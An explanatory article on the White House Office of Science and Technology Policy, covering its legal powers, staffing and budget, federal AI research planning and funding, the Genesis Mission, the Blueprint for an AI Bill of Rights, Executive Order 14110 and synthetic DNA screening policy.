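# The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and US AI policy

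## What the office is and what it can do

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is a small office in the Executive Office of the President, the group of staffs that work directly for the president. Congress created it in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology and to help coordinate the federal agencies that conduct or fund research. Since 2016, OSTP has written or coordinated many of the main US government documents on artificial intelligence (AI), including research plans, a set of principles for protecting the public from automated systems, and the July 2025 AI Action Plan.

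The office advises, coordinates and drafts documents, but it cannot regulate and funds almost no research itself. Companies can ignore its documents without breaking the law, though an agency that does so may have to answer to the president or to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the president's budget and can issue binding instructions to agencies. OSTP's documents take effect when someone with money or legal authority acts on them, which explains most of its record on AI.

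### The 1976 act and the director's two jobs

Presidents had science advisers well before 1976, but any president could abolish the role, as Richard Nixon did in 1973. Congress then put the role into law, as Blevins (2023) recounts in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, an overview for the Congressional Research Service. The office's founding law, the *National Science and Technology Policy, Organization, and Priorities Act of 1976*, requires the director to advise the president on the scientific side of national concerns, evaluate the federal research effort, help OMB review research budgets, and help the president lead and coordinate research programs across agencies. Congress later added a review of American science and technology every four years, followed by a four-year national strategy.

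None of these duties lets the director issue rules, fine companies or order agencies to spend money. Congress authorized agencies to give the director the information he asks for but did not require them to, and it told him to use other bodies' people and facilities "with their consent". Under another clause, the director also performs any other functions the president assigns, so a president who cares about the office can give it much more to do than the listed duties suggest.

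The director often holds a second title, assistant to the president for science and technology. The Senate must confirm the director, but the president can appoint the assistant without its approval, and Congress cannot insist that the same person hold both posts. Blevins notes that the assistant's job may bring more status, better access to the president and the ability to give confidential advice. It also complicates oversight, because executive-branch officials have claimed that Congress cannot compel close presidential advisers to testify. Several congressional committees, and the only court to address the question directly, have rejected that claim. The directors under George W. Bush and in Donald Trump's first term lacked the second title. Michael Kratsios, the director since 2025, holds both.

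Below the director, the law allows up to four associate directors, also subject to Senate confirmation, and the president may name one of them US chief technology officer. Barack Obama created that post in 2009, according to the American Institute of Physics tracker *Office of Science and Technology Policy*. Presidents often leave these seats empty. *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* (Blevins and Roan, 2023) reviewed 45 years of appointments and found that four confirmed associate directors had served at once for only about five years in total. Joe Biden had nominated nobody by July 2023. In May of that year the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which Congress had set up, urged him to appoint a chief technology officer immediately for the sake of consistent AI policy, but he never did. The Senate confirmed Ethan Klein, a technology adviser from Trump's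 first term, as chief technology officer in December 2025. The post had been vacant for nearly five years, according to Nextgov's *Senate confirms Ethan Klein to be fifth US CTO* (2025).

It is hard to say how much the vacancy weakened the office. Blevins and Roan point out that Senate-confirmed officials sometimes have more influence in disputes between agencies, but that a principal deputy seems to have done part of the job. The vacancy did not stop the office from publishing its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in 2022, though a confirmed officer might have had more success getting agencies to follow what the office published.

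### The two councils

The office does much of its coordinating through the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which Bill Clinton created by executive order in 1993. An executive order is a presidential instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it. The NSTC is formally a cabinet-level body chaired by the president, but Blevins writes that the president and cabinet officials rarely attend its meetings. OSTP staff and officials on loan do the work with agency staff, in committees, subcommittees and working groups.

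The NSTC has no appropriation of its own. Participating agencies contribute to its running costs, which were about $12 million in fiscal year 2010 and $18 million in 2018, more than Congress gives OSTP. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2019) reports that some experts have argued that the council has too little authority over the agencies it is supposed to coordinate. The complaint seems fair, but agencies in the working groups help write the plans, which gives them more reason to follow them than if outsiders had written them. However, such plans tend to contain what the agencies were already willing to do.

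The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) gives the president advice from people outside government. George H. W. Bush set it up in 1990, and every president since has re-established it by executive order. Its members work without pay, the Department of Energy covers its costs, and OSTP supplies administrative support. Trump re-established it in January 2025 but named no members until March 2026. The members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Sergey Brin of Google, who have large financial stakes in AI. *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council*, a notice from the American Educational Research Association, contrasts the council's emphasis on AI and quantum technology with the broader panels of the past. Kratsios co-chairs the council with David Sacks, previously the administration's AI and crypto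 adviser.

### Money and staff

Congress gave the office $7.965 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as for 2025, and the administration has requested the same amount for 2027. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the House Science Committee's briefing paper for a July 2026 hearing with Kratsios, gives these figures. The money supported 24 full-time posts in fiscal 2025, and the 2026 estimate and 2027 request are both for 33. On the day of the hearing, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported a federal pledge of more than 600 times the office's annual budget. Other agencies hold such money, though OSTP can help decide what it is for.

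The office has more staff than funded posts because it borrows many of them. Most of the borrowed staff are "detailees", civil servants whose home agencies normally keep paying them. Others come from universities, state governments or nonprofit organizations under a federal exchange program, and some are fellows on outside stipends. The latest full breakdown in the two 2023 studies dates from February 2020, when the office had 71 people: 25 political and career staff, 3 consultants, 34 detailees, 4 people on the exchange program and 5 fellows. This means 43 of the 71, about three in five, were on loan.

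The share of borrowed staff varies by administration. Blevins and Roan put it at more than half under George W. Bush and in Trump's first term, and at about two-thirds under Clinton and Obama. Biden's office listed 136 staff in October 2022 but did not say who paid them. It had 26 funded posts in fiscal 2022 and an estimated 42 in 2023, so well over half of the staff were probably borrowed.

Borrowing staff lets a small office bring in expertise quickly, but it has also raised concerns about conflicts of interest. Blevins and Roan recount a *Politico* report that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had helped fund the salaries of more than two dozen Biden officials through a nonprofit, the Federation of American Scientists. At least two of them worked at OSTP, one as chief of staff for six weeks. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest because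 these officials could shape policy in fields where Schmidt had investments. Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic organization, denied any undue influence, saying that it was one of many contributors, that the office was "chronically underfunded", and that the 1976 act expressly permits the use of outside personnel. The legal point is reasonable, but it does not address the concern about who pays these staff.

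### What the office can issue

The office has no regulatory power, so it depends on documents that vary widely in force. They carry much more force when another official's authority is added to the office's own. In September 2025, for example, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Vought and Kratsios, 2025) set out research priorities for the heads of all departments and agencies. Kratsios signed it for OSTP and Russell Vought for OMB. Vought's signature matters more to an agency because the agency has to negotiate its budget with OMB a few months later.

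| Instrument, weakest first | Who must obey it | Who can undo it | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Nobody | Any later administration, by ignoring it | *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2016 |
| Request for information (a call for public comments ahead of a policy) | Nobody | The office, by dropping the subject | Comments for the AI Action Plan, 2025 |
| Non-binding framework | Nobody, unless an agency writes it into its own rules | The office or a later president | *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, 2022 |
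| NSTC plan | Nobody by law; agencies on the council have reason to follow it | A later NSTC, with a new plan | National AI research and development strategic plan |
| Annual research-priorities memo, signed with OMB | Agencies take it into account in their budget requests; Congress need not | The next memo, or Congress through its spending decisions | Memo for fiscal 2027 |
| Draft executive order | Nobody until the president signs; then federal agencies | A later president, Congress or a court | Order on exporting American AI, July 2025 |
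| Duty given by statute | OSTP and any agency that Congress names | Congress, unless a court strikes it down | National AI Initiative Act of 2020 |

The rows are ordered by formal force, which is a rough guide to effect. A report that persuades a president can matter more than a statutory duty that nobody enforces. Statutory duties also fall mainly on the government itself. In the 2020 act, Congress told OSTP to coordinate federal AI research but gave it no authority over AI companies. It is often unclear who drafted an executive order, because only the president signs it. OSTP's role in carrying out the AI exports order is documented in the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), which lists the office alongside the Commerce and State departments.

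Under Kratsios the office has also begun to number some of its documents as National Science and Technology Memoranda. The White House's *Science* page lists six, including the fiscal 2027 priorities memo and one on "adversarial distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of an American one. The numbering adds no legal force, and each memorandum binds agencies only as far as OMB, the president or a statute backs it.

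### How directors change the office's weight

Although the 1976 act has remained in force, the office has been closely involved in policymaking in some years and had almost no staff in others. Much of that variation depends on who runs the office and how much the president wants from them.

From January 2017 until January 2019 the office had no confirmed director. Its total staff fell from 135 to 45 by November 2017, and funded posts reached a low of 19 in 2018. CBS News reported that the science division had no staff left. Grant's *White House Science Office in Flux* reports that an official disputed this, saying that three people had left because their agreed terms had ended and that plenty of staff with doctorates were still working on science.

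Kratsios led technology policy, including work on AI, while the office had no director. He had a politics degree from Princeton and had been chief of staff to the investor Peter Thiel before he joined the White House in 2017. Physics World's *Trump nominates AI experts for key science positions* describes him as effectively the president's science adviser until Kelvin Droegemeier, a meteorologist, arrived as director. The Senate unanimously confirmed Kratsios as an associate director in August 2019, and he became chief technology officer. He later served as acting under secretary of defense for research and engineering.

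Biden, by contrast, put his science adviser in the Cabinet, the first president to do so. Supporters had long argued that cabinet rank would give the director more influence inside the White House. The first director with that rank, the geneticist and mathematician Eric Lander, took office in June 2021 and resigned in February 2022 after an internal investigation found that he had bullied staff. Biden then split the roles of director and science adviser. Alondra Nelson, who led the office's science and society team, performed the director's duties, while Francis Collins, a former head of the National Institutes of Health, became acting science adviser. Arati Prabhakar, who had run the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, took over both roles in October 2022, the month the office released the *Blueprint*. She kept them, with the cabinet seat, until January 2025.

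Kratsios returned as director in March 2025, when the Senate confirmed him by 74 votes to 25. The office then led the writing of the AI Action Plan in a year when it had only 24 funded posts, compared with an estimated 42 for fiscal 2023. Headcount is evidently a poor predictor of influence. It is harder to tell how much of the office's influence was due to Kratsios, because the White House had already made AI a priority when he returned.

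### A test of effect

The office publishes far more than it can enforce. Its achievements are better measured by whether its documents led to money, binding instructions or laws, and whether those results survived the next president, than by how many documents it published. Money means an appropriation or a funded program that can be traced to the document. A binding instruction might be an executive order or an OMB directive.

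Tracing OSTP's effect on agencies takes care, because an agency may cite an OSTP plan for work it already intended to do. A new administration may also publicly revoke a policy and then restore most of its requirements under another name. Policies and advisory bodies can last without a statute. PCAST has existed since 1990 on executive orders alone because each new president chose to renew it.

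## Planning and funding AI research

Federal agencies spend about $4 billion a year on AI research, by the latest count. To affect this spending, OSTP has to influence the agencies' budget requests before they go to Congress.

### The yearly cycle

Every few years, a committee of the NSTC writes a strategy for AI research. Each summer or fall, the directors of OSTP and OMB send agencies a memo on what to favor in their next budget requests. The agencies negotiate those requests with OMB, the president sends Congress a combined budget, and Congress decides how much to appropriate. The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD), which coordinates federal computing research under a 1991 law, then adds up the AI spending and reports it to Congress.

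The memo for fiscal 2028, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), told agencies to treat the Genesis Mission, the administration's program for using AI in science, as "a central R&D priority". Because companies already invest heavily in AI, the memo steered agencies toward work that industry is unlikely to do alone, such as shared scientific datasets and AI models for particular sciences.

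Agencies have to account for the memo only "as appropriate". However, they had 90 days to write plans for carrying out parts of it, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). UIDP's *3-Minute Read* (2026), a briefing from a membership group for universities and companies, adds that the deadline applies to agencies with research budgets of at least $3 billion, and that the plans must cover fiscal 2026 and 2027. The memo therefore affects money that agencies already have, as well as their next requests.

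Lawmakers have also disagreed with the president's requests. The president requested a 15% cut to the Department of Energy's Office of Science, one of the main funders of AI for science, but in May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee proposed a 1% increase, according to AIP's *The Week of May 25, 2026* (2026).

### What the AI totals measure

NITRD counts two kinds of AI research. Core AI covers projects mainly about AI, such as general methods for machine vision. Crosscutting AI is the AI portion of work that agencies file under another heading, such as robotics or data management. The table shows the sum of the two. The first column comes from GovWin's *AI R&D in the FY 2023 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2022), the second from NITRD's web tables, and the third from NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026).

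| Fiscal year | Late 2022 report | November 2024 report | May 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.8 billion (request) | $3.12 billion (actual) | – |
| 2024 | – | $2.98 billion (enacted) | $3.91 billion (actual) |
| 2025 | – | $3.32 billion (request) | $4.19 billion (estimate) |
| 2026 | – | – | $2.82 billion (request) |

The total for 2024 grew by more than $900 million between one report and the next, partly because agencies often spend more on AI than Congress first appears to have set aside for it. NITRD also now includes supplemental funds, which it used to list separately, though these account for only about $78 million of core AI research in 2024. The first count, for fiscal 2020, showed a request of about $974 million, excluding defense. GovWin notes that the Defense Department began reporting its AI research in the 2023 report, so comparing the 2020 figure directly with today's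 $4 billion would exaggerate the growth.

The crosscutting figures also depend heavily on how agencies estimate them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) accounts for more than half of the crosscutting total. In all three years of the latest report, it classed 40.3% of its data-management research as AI, which suggests that it applies a fixed ratio rather than counting projects. If so, any cut to NIH's data-management research will appear as a cut to AI, even if its AI projects keep their funding.

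The 2026 request is about a third below the 2025 estimate, the same proportional cut as for federal computing research as a whole. Core AI would be cut by 22%. At the National Science Foundation (NSF), the request would cut core AI by 25% and all computing research by 57%. The administration thus favored AI mostly by cutting it less than other computing research. NITRD attributes the overall drop mainly to efficiency savings and to the fact that actual spending tends to exceed requests. The 2025 figures give some support to the second explanation, but it can hardly account for a 57% reduction.

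Spending in 2026 will probably exceed the request, because Congress kept NSF's overall budget at about $8.8 billion. NITRD published these figures a year after the president's budget and seven months into the fiscal year they cover, too late to inform decisions on that year's spending.

### Three strategic plans

The *National AI R&D Strategic Plan* of 2016 had seven strategies: long-term research, human-AI collaboration, ethical and social questions, safety and security, shared datasets, standards and benchmarks, and the research workforce. The first Trump administration added an eighth in 2019, on partnerships with industry and others outside government. The Biden administration added a ninth in 2023, on international collaboration.

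*Comments to OSTP and NITRD* (2025), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, describes the plan as always reflecting the priorities of the administration in power. The plan's emphasis does reflect those priorities, but three administrations kept the same seven strategies, which is unsurprising because agencies help to write the plans.

All three plans covered safety research under the fourth strategy. The 2016 plan discussed AI systems that might rewrite their own software. It called for research on monitoring such systems, confining them during testing, and having them learn what their users value. The 2019 update kept this material and added more on making AI robust and trustworthy. The 2023 plan separated building safe AI from securing it against attack, and listed existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) among the long-term dangers.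 None of the plans set aside money for this work, and NITRD's tables do not show how much agencies spent on it.

### What has followed since 2025

In April 2025 OSTP asked the public how to rewrite the 2023 research plan. The new plan would cover the next three to five years, according to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*. ANSI's *Accelerate AI-Driven Innovation* (2025), a notice from the body that coordinates US technical standards, highlighted research on AI standards, security and reliability among the possible priorities in the request. The comment period closed that May, and in July the AI Action Plan described the new research plan as forthcoming. The new plan does not appear among the office's White House news releases from May to October 2026. In the meantime, the annual memos and the Genesis Mission have set many of the research priorities.

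OSTP also has a second AI plan to produce. In August 2026 it published the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), which the CHIPS and Science Act requires after each National Security Strategy. OSTP and the National Security Council promised more detailed strategies or plans for the technologies on its list, including AI, but set no date. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, pointed out that the AI plan was still to come and that the strategy did not mention open-weight AI (models that anyone can download and run). The omission may mean little, since OSTP described its lists of subfields as illustrative.

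The strategy makes AI and autonomy one of three priorities for military advantage, alongside undersea and space technology. It also lists AI among the technologies that could transform national security in ways nobody can yet predict, because approaching or achieving artificial general intelligence "could present fundamentally new opportunities and threats". OSTP calls for the United States to lead in developing such technologies so that a breakthrough elsewhere does not surprise it, and rules out halting progress. Elsewhere, the strategy leaves room for "cooperative mutual restraint" with rivals, though its examples are weapons of mass destruction, not AI.

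An appendix updates the office's list of critical and emerging technologies. AI and autonomy is one of 14 areas, and its 12 subfields include "interpretability and control" and "adversarial robustness and AI security". CADE's *White House revises US critical technology priorities for national security* says these receive more emphasis than before. Some research that earlier plans treated as AI safety is thus still a federal priority, now for national security reasons. Agencies should plan in line with the strategy, but it includes no funding.

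### From a presidential initiative to a statute

The first Trump administration's AI policy took shape at a White House summit in May 2018, where officials met company executives and researchers. Kratsios, then deputy chief technology officer, announced a Select Committee on AI within the NSTC, made up of senior research officials from across the government. In February 2019 Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which launched the American AI Initiative. It had five lines of action:

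- make AI research a priority in agency budgets;
- give researchers more access to federal data and computing;
- develop technical standards and guidance for regulators;
- train workers;
- promote American AI abroad while protecting it from rivals.

Critics objected that the order contained no new money. An executive order cannot appropriate money, but this one also set no spending target. The administration responded a year later in its February 2020 budget, which proposed to double nondefense AI research spending by fiscal 2022. That June, PCAST's *Recommendations for Strengthening American Leadership in Industries of the Future* called for a tenfold increase over ten years. Both were only proposals. A more certain result of the order is the AI count, which NITRD began in response to it. In January 2026, Kratsios still traced the administration's AI strategy to the order, according to Broadband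 Breakfast's *CES2026* (2026).

Congress gave the arrangement a firmer legal basis in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021, as part of the annual defense bill. The act required an interagency committee, an outside advisory committee and regular reports on spending. The Select Committee took on the role of the interagency committee. The act also put NSF in charge of a network of AI research institutes, on which agencies spent $118.5 million in fiscal 2023, and created a National AI Initiative Office inside OSTP to support the two committees and serve as a point of contact for agencies, companies and universities.

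The office now has little visible role, and the coordination and reporting that Congress set it up to support have evidently outlasted it. The office's initials appeared next to NITRD's in the title of the November 2024 budget report. The May 2026 report, which meets the same legal reporting duty, came from the NITRD subcommittee alone, and its list of abbreviations includes the act but not the office. The act authorized spending only through fiscal 2025, and the House Science Committee held a hearing in January 2026 partly to prepare for renewing the act.

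### The National AI Research Resource

The act also led to OSTP's most detailed attempt to estimate the cost of an AI research program. Congress wanted to know how to give academic researchers the computing power and data that large companies have, so it created a task force led by OSTP and NSF. In January 2023 the task force proposed a National AI Research Resource costing $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would buy computing, data and other resources in three rounds of $750 million, one every two years. Running the system would cost another $55 million to $65 million a year.

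NSF started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 outside partners, including technology companies that contributed computing time. NSF requested $30 million for the pilot's second year, about 7% of the task force's proposed average of about $433 million a year. PCAST's April 2024 report, *Supercharging Research*, urged the government to expand shared computing and data through the resource.

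By July 2026 the resource had become part of the Genesis Mission. UIDP writes that it "increasingly appears to be used exclusively" to support the mission. Among the sums NSF announced that month, UIDP lists $400 million for a network of automated laboratories but nothing for the resource itself. The pilot had survived a change of president, but the resource did not receive anything close to the $2.6 billion. The task force had designed it as a general service for researchers who lacked computing power, but those whose work does not fit the mission may now find it harder to use.

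### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025, to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The energy secretary builds and runs its main component, a platform that connects federal datasets, supercomputers and AI models. The president's assistant for science and technology provides "general leadership" and coordinates the agencies through the NSTC, according to FedScoop's *Trump order calls for integrated AI platform led by Energy secretary, OSTP*. Kratsios therefore leads the mission in that role, not as OSTP director, though the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, a list of the mission's scientific challenges, names OSTP as the coordinator.

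The Energy Department announced a first $320 million in December 2025, largely for projects at its own laboratories, as Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, reported. In July 2026 it chose another 278 projects, 168 of them led by universities. The same day, Kratsios announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) includes datasets and research facilities among the contributions, as well as research awards. UIDP and AIP give these figures for the main agencies:

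| Agency | Announced contribution |
|---|---|
| Defense Department | Over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in 2027 |
| NIH | Over $1.2 billion in 2026 and 2027 funding "aligned" with the mission |
| NSF | $483 million in awards, plus a planned program of up to $100 million |
| Energy Department | $293 million offered for the 278 projects |
| NASA | Over $100 million over the next few years (estimate) |

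These add up to about $3.7 billion. At least $1.3 billion of that depended on fiscal 2027 appropriations that Congress had not yet made. The "aligned" funding can also include research that NIH would have supported anyway. Companies and other partners promised over $800 million more, some of it in kind, such as Google's $40 million in AI usage and cloud credits.

Very little of the federal money is new. UIDP reports that Congress had appropriated only $300 million for the mission by late July, about 6% of the announced $5 billion, and that the administration had requested $1 billion for 2027. According to Kovac, Kratsios told the House Science Committee that the $5 billion would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. Congressional staff worried that the mission would take money from programs Congress had already funded. At the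 hearing, members cited a *Nature* report that the administration was redirecting about $1.5 billion of NSF money to White House initiatives. Kratsios referred questions about allocations to NSF.

The mission is still a considerable success for OSTP, because the office has persuaded about 20 agencies to put money or data behind a priority it coordinates. American science may gain less, depending on what the agencies give up. Ramzanali, a former official quoted by Tech Policy Press, welcomed the Energy Department's awards but worried that the president's 2027 budget would cut 55% from NSF, which had funded much of the research that led to modern AI.

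## Setting principles and safeguards, 2016 to 2024

Between 2016 and 2024, three administrations issued principles and rules for preventing harm from AI, and OSTP contributed to most of them. Nearly all either bound only federal agencies or were nonbinding. The only new legal duty for companies was a reporting requirement in Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Trump revoked less than 15 months later.

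### The 2016 report

OSTP began by consulting the public. Between May and July 2016, it co-hosted five workshops, which drew more than 2,000 people. Its call for written comments received 161 responses. That October, the government published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

The council advised that when AI changes a product an agency regulates, such as a car, the agency should first check whether its existing rules cover the risk, and adapt them if they do not. It said agencies should also consider the risks that AI reduces. Most people who sent comments opposed broad regulation of AI research or practice at that point. The council's main example was the Department of Transportation, which was hiring experts, setting up test sites for self-driving cars and drones, and planning to permit more uses as evidence of safe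 operation accumulated. Because this approach requires regulators to understand the technology, the council also urged agencies to give technical experts a senior role in writing rules.

The council also considered machines that might improve themselves until people could no longer understand or control them. It concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost the same things whether or not they were justified: fix existing security, privacy and safety problems, and fund research on longer-term ones. The council also expected AI as capable as a person in every area to be at least decades away, and in a covering letter the director of OSTP and the chief technology officer called it very unlikely within 20 years.

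Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, criticized the council for repeating a comparison between AI and mobile computing. He thought AI should be compared to the appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He speculated that OSTP's staff knew this but did not want to alarm the public. The council's argument about policy was reasonable in 2016, but it holds only while present and future dangers call for the same measures. By 2023 those measures had begun to diverge. Biden's requirement that companies report very large training runs makes little sense unless the model's capability is itself a worry.

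### Principles in the first Trump term

In May 2019 the United States backed the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. The principles, which are not legally binding, call for AI that is fair, transparent, secure and accountable. More than 40 countries signed on, according to *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025), a history of the federal rules on agencies' use of AI.

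At home the administration was more worried about overregulation. Executive Order 13859, which launched the American AI Initiative, required OMB to write guidance for regulators in coordination with OSTP. The resulting memo, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020), usually known as M-21-06, told agencies to avoid needlessly hampering AI and not to hold it to "an impossibly high standard". Before regulating, agencies were to compare an AI system with whatever it would replace and consider alternatives such as voluntary standards or pilot programs that waive existing rules. The memo also suggested that agencies could sometimes use their powers against inconsistent state laws.

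Vought set out ten principles, including public participation, fairness, and safety and security. They covered private-sector uses of "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, but not the government's own use. The technical appendix contains a warning that an AI system pursuing its defined goals may diverge from what people intended, which is close to what researchers call the alignment problem. Vought left each agency to decide what to do about this risk.

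Few agencies did much in response to M-21-06. Agencies with regulatory powers had to submit plans by May 17, 2021, four months after Trump left office. The Department of Energy's response, *M-21-06* (2021), states only that the department "has no information." By late 2022, most of the agencies that probably owed a plan had not submitted one.

OSTP was partly to blame. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that OSTP had never told agencies which of them had to comply. GAO recommended in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that OSTP send them a list. OSTP disagreed, and by July 2024 it had reported no progress. Sending a list requires neither money nor regulatory power, so OSTP's usual weaknesses do not explain this failure.

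Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed in December 2020, set nine principles for agencies' own use of AI, including accuracy and accountability, and required each agency to publish an inventory of its uses. In 2022 Congress wrote the inventory requirement into law and told the Office of Management and Budget to draw on the principles.

The early inventories were poor. GAO examined 23 large civilian agencies and found that 20 had reported about 1,200 current or planned uses, but only about 200 were in operation. Fifteen of the 20 inventories had gaps or errors, and two listed systems that the agencies later decided were not AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that listed uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, though better reporting may account for some of the increase. Without an inventory, neither OMB nor the public can tell which systems need safeguards,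 although the inventory itself does not restrict their use.

### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

In October 2021 Eric Lander and Alondra Nelson of OSTP argued in *Wired* that Americans needed a bill of rights for AI. They proposed, for example, a right to know when AI influences a decision about you and a right to recourse if it harms you. To enforce such rights, they suggested that the government could refuse to buy products that violated them, or Congress could pass new laws. At the same time OSTP asked the public about biometric technologies, which use faces, voices and other physical traits to identify people or try to read their emotions.

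The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* followed a year later. It has five principles, each with real or likely examples of harm:

- Safe and effective systems. Hundreds of hospitals used a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An independent study found that it performed worse than its designer claimed and wore staff out with false alarms.
- Protection from algorithmic discrimination. A lender's model tended to charge more to applicants who had attended historically Black colleges, even after allowing for other factors relevant to credit.
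- Data privacy. An insurer might use a person's social media posts to set the price of life insurance.
- Notice and explanation. A police system put people on a watch list for gun violence without telling them why.
- Human alternatives. Colorado required people claiming unemployment benefits to verify their identity with a smartphone, and those without one had no easy way to reach a person instead.

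A longer technical section describes what developers and users of such systems should do, including testing them under realistic conditions. However, a disclaimer at the front states that the Blueprint is neither binding nor official government policy. The Blueprint also omits Lander and Nelson's earlier ideas for enforcement.

Critics attacked the Blueprint from both sides. Some called it toothless. Russell Wald, of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), regretted that there was still no coherent federal policy for monitoring and auditing AI. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, thought Americans did not need special rules for algorithms because existing laws already protected them. In January 2023 two House Republican committee chairs, Frank Lucas and James Comer, wrote to OSTP that the Blueprint conflicted with the AI risk management framework that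 Congress had told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write. They worried that companies would get mixed messages.

Sorelle Friedler, who helped write the Blueprint, and Andrew Selbst, a law professor, have since replied to some of this. They argue that the Blueprint and the NIST framework serve different purposes. NIST lets each organization decide how much risk to accept, so one that accepts a lot of risk could follow the framework while doing very little. OSTP named particular harms, such as losing access to housing or health care, that any user of AI should guard against. On this view, a company could follow both documents, though Lucas and Comer were right that they differ.

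In response to the criticism that the Blueprint was not binding, Friedler and Selbst point out that OMB later turned many of its practices into requirements for federal agencies. This is a good answer for government, but the Blueprint also covered private lenders, employers and insurers, and no federal rule ever required them to follow it. For the same reason, the Blueprint itself could hardly have burdened innovation, though its critics may have feared that lawmakers would copy it.

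### From voluntary commitments to Executive Order 14110

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the Blueprint, and the White House began to focus more on the companies building the most capable models. On May 4, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The same day, the White House announced research funding, a public exercise to find flaws in AI models, and forthcoming OMB rules for agencies.

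In July seven companies, including those behind the leading chatbots, made voluntary commitments to test models before release with outside help, share information about risks, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September. The White House obtained these promises quickly and without legislation, but it could not punish a company for breaking them.

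Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, coordinated the White House's AI work, and OSTP contributed alongside the National Security Council and other offices. Under the order, Reed also chaired a new White House AI Council, whose many members included OSTP's director.

The order's reporting rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Any company training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in total had to tell the Commerce Department about its plans, its protection of the model weights and the results of its safety tests. A cluster of 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second would take about 290 days to reach that threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about a fifth of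 that amount, so Biden's officials were aiming at the next generation of models. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower.

Regulators like computing power as a trigger because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. But computing power is a rough guide to danger because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. Biden therefore allowed the Commerce Department to revise the threshold.

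OSTP's own duties were more modest. It had 45 days to identify, with OMB, where the government most needed AI staff, and 180 days to write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. PCAST, which OSTP supports, had to report on AI in research. Agencies followed this order more closely than M-21-06. GAO checked 13 of the order's management and hiring requirements and found that agencies had implemented them.

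### DNA screening from 2023 to 2026

Laboratories routinely order synthetic DNA online, and some make it themselves on benchtop machines. To screen an order, a supplier checks who the customer is and whether the requested sequence could come from something dangerous, such as a deadly virus. Biden's officials included screening in an AI order because AI might help people without much training make biological weapons. A supplier that refuses a suspicious order can stop such a person even if they have already received harmful advice from an AI model.

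The government had recommended screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids since 2010, but only as good practice, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). OSTP issued its framework on April 29, 2024. It had no power over suppliers, so it used research grants. Scientists with federal life-science funding could buy only from suppliers that followed the framework, according to the health department's preparedness office (ASPR) in *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The framework's weakness was that suppliers attested to their own compliance. In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) blamed this for "dangerous gaps" and called for audits and test orders designed to evade screening.

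After revoking Biden's AI order, Trump told OSTP in May 2025 to revise or replace the nucleic acid synthesis screening framework within 90 days. That July the AI Action Plan gave OSTP a related task, which Curl's catalog of the plan's assignments lists as a mechanism for keeping malicious customers away from DNA synthesis. The 90 days ran out in August 2025 without a new framework. In June 2026 researchers, former officials and the heads of major AI companies called on Congress to make screening mandatory (GEN, *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Later that month Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) wrote to Kratsios that more than 400 days had passed since Trump's order and asked when the replacement would appear.

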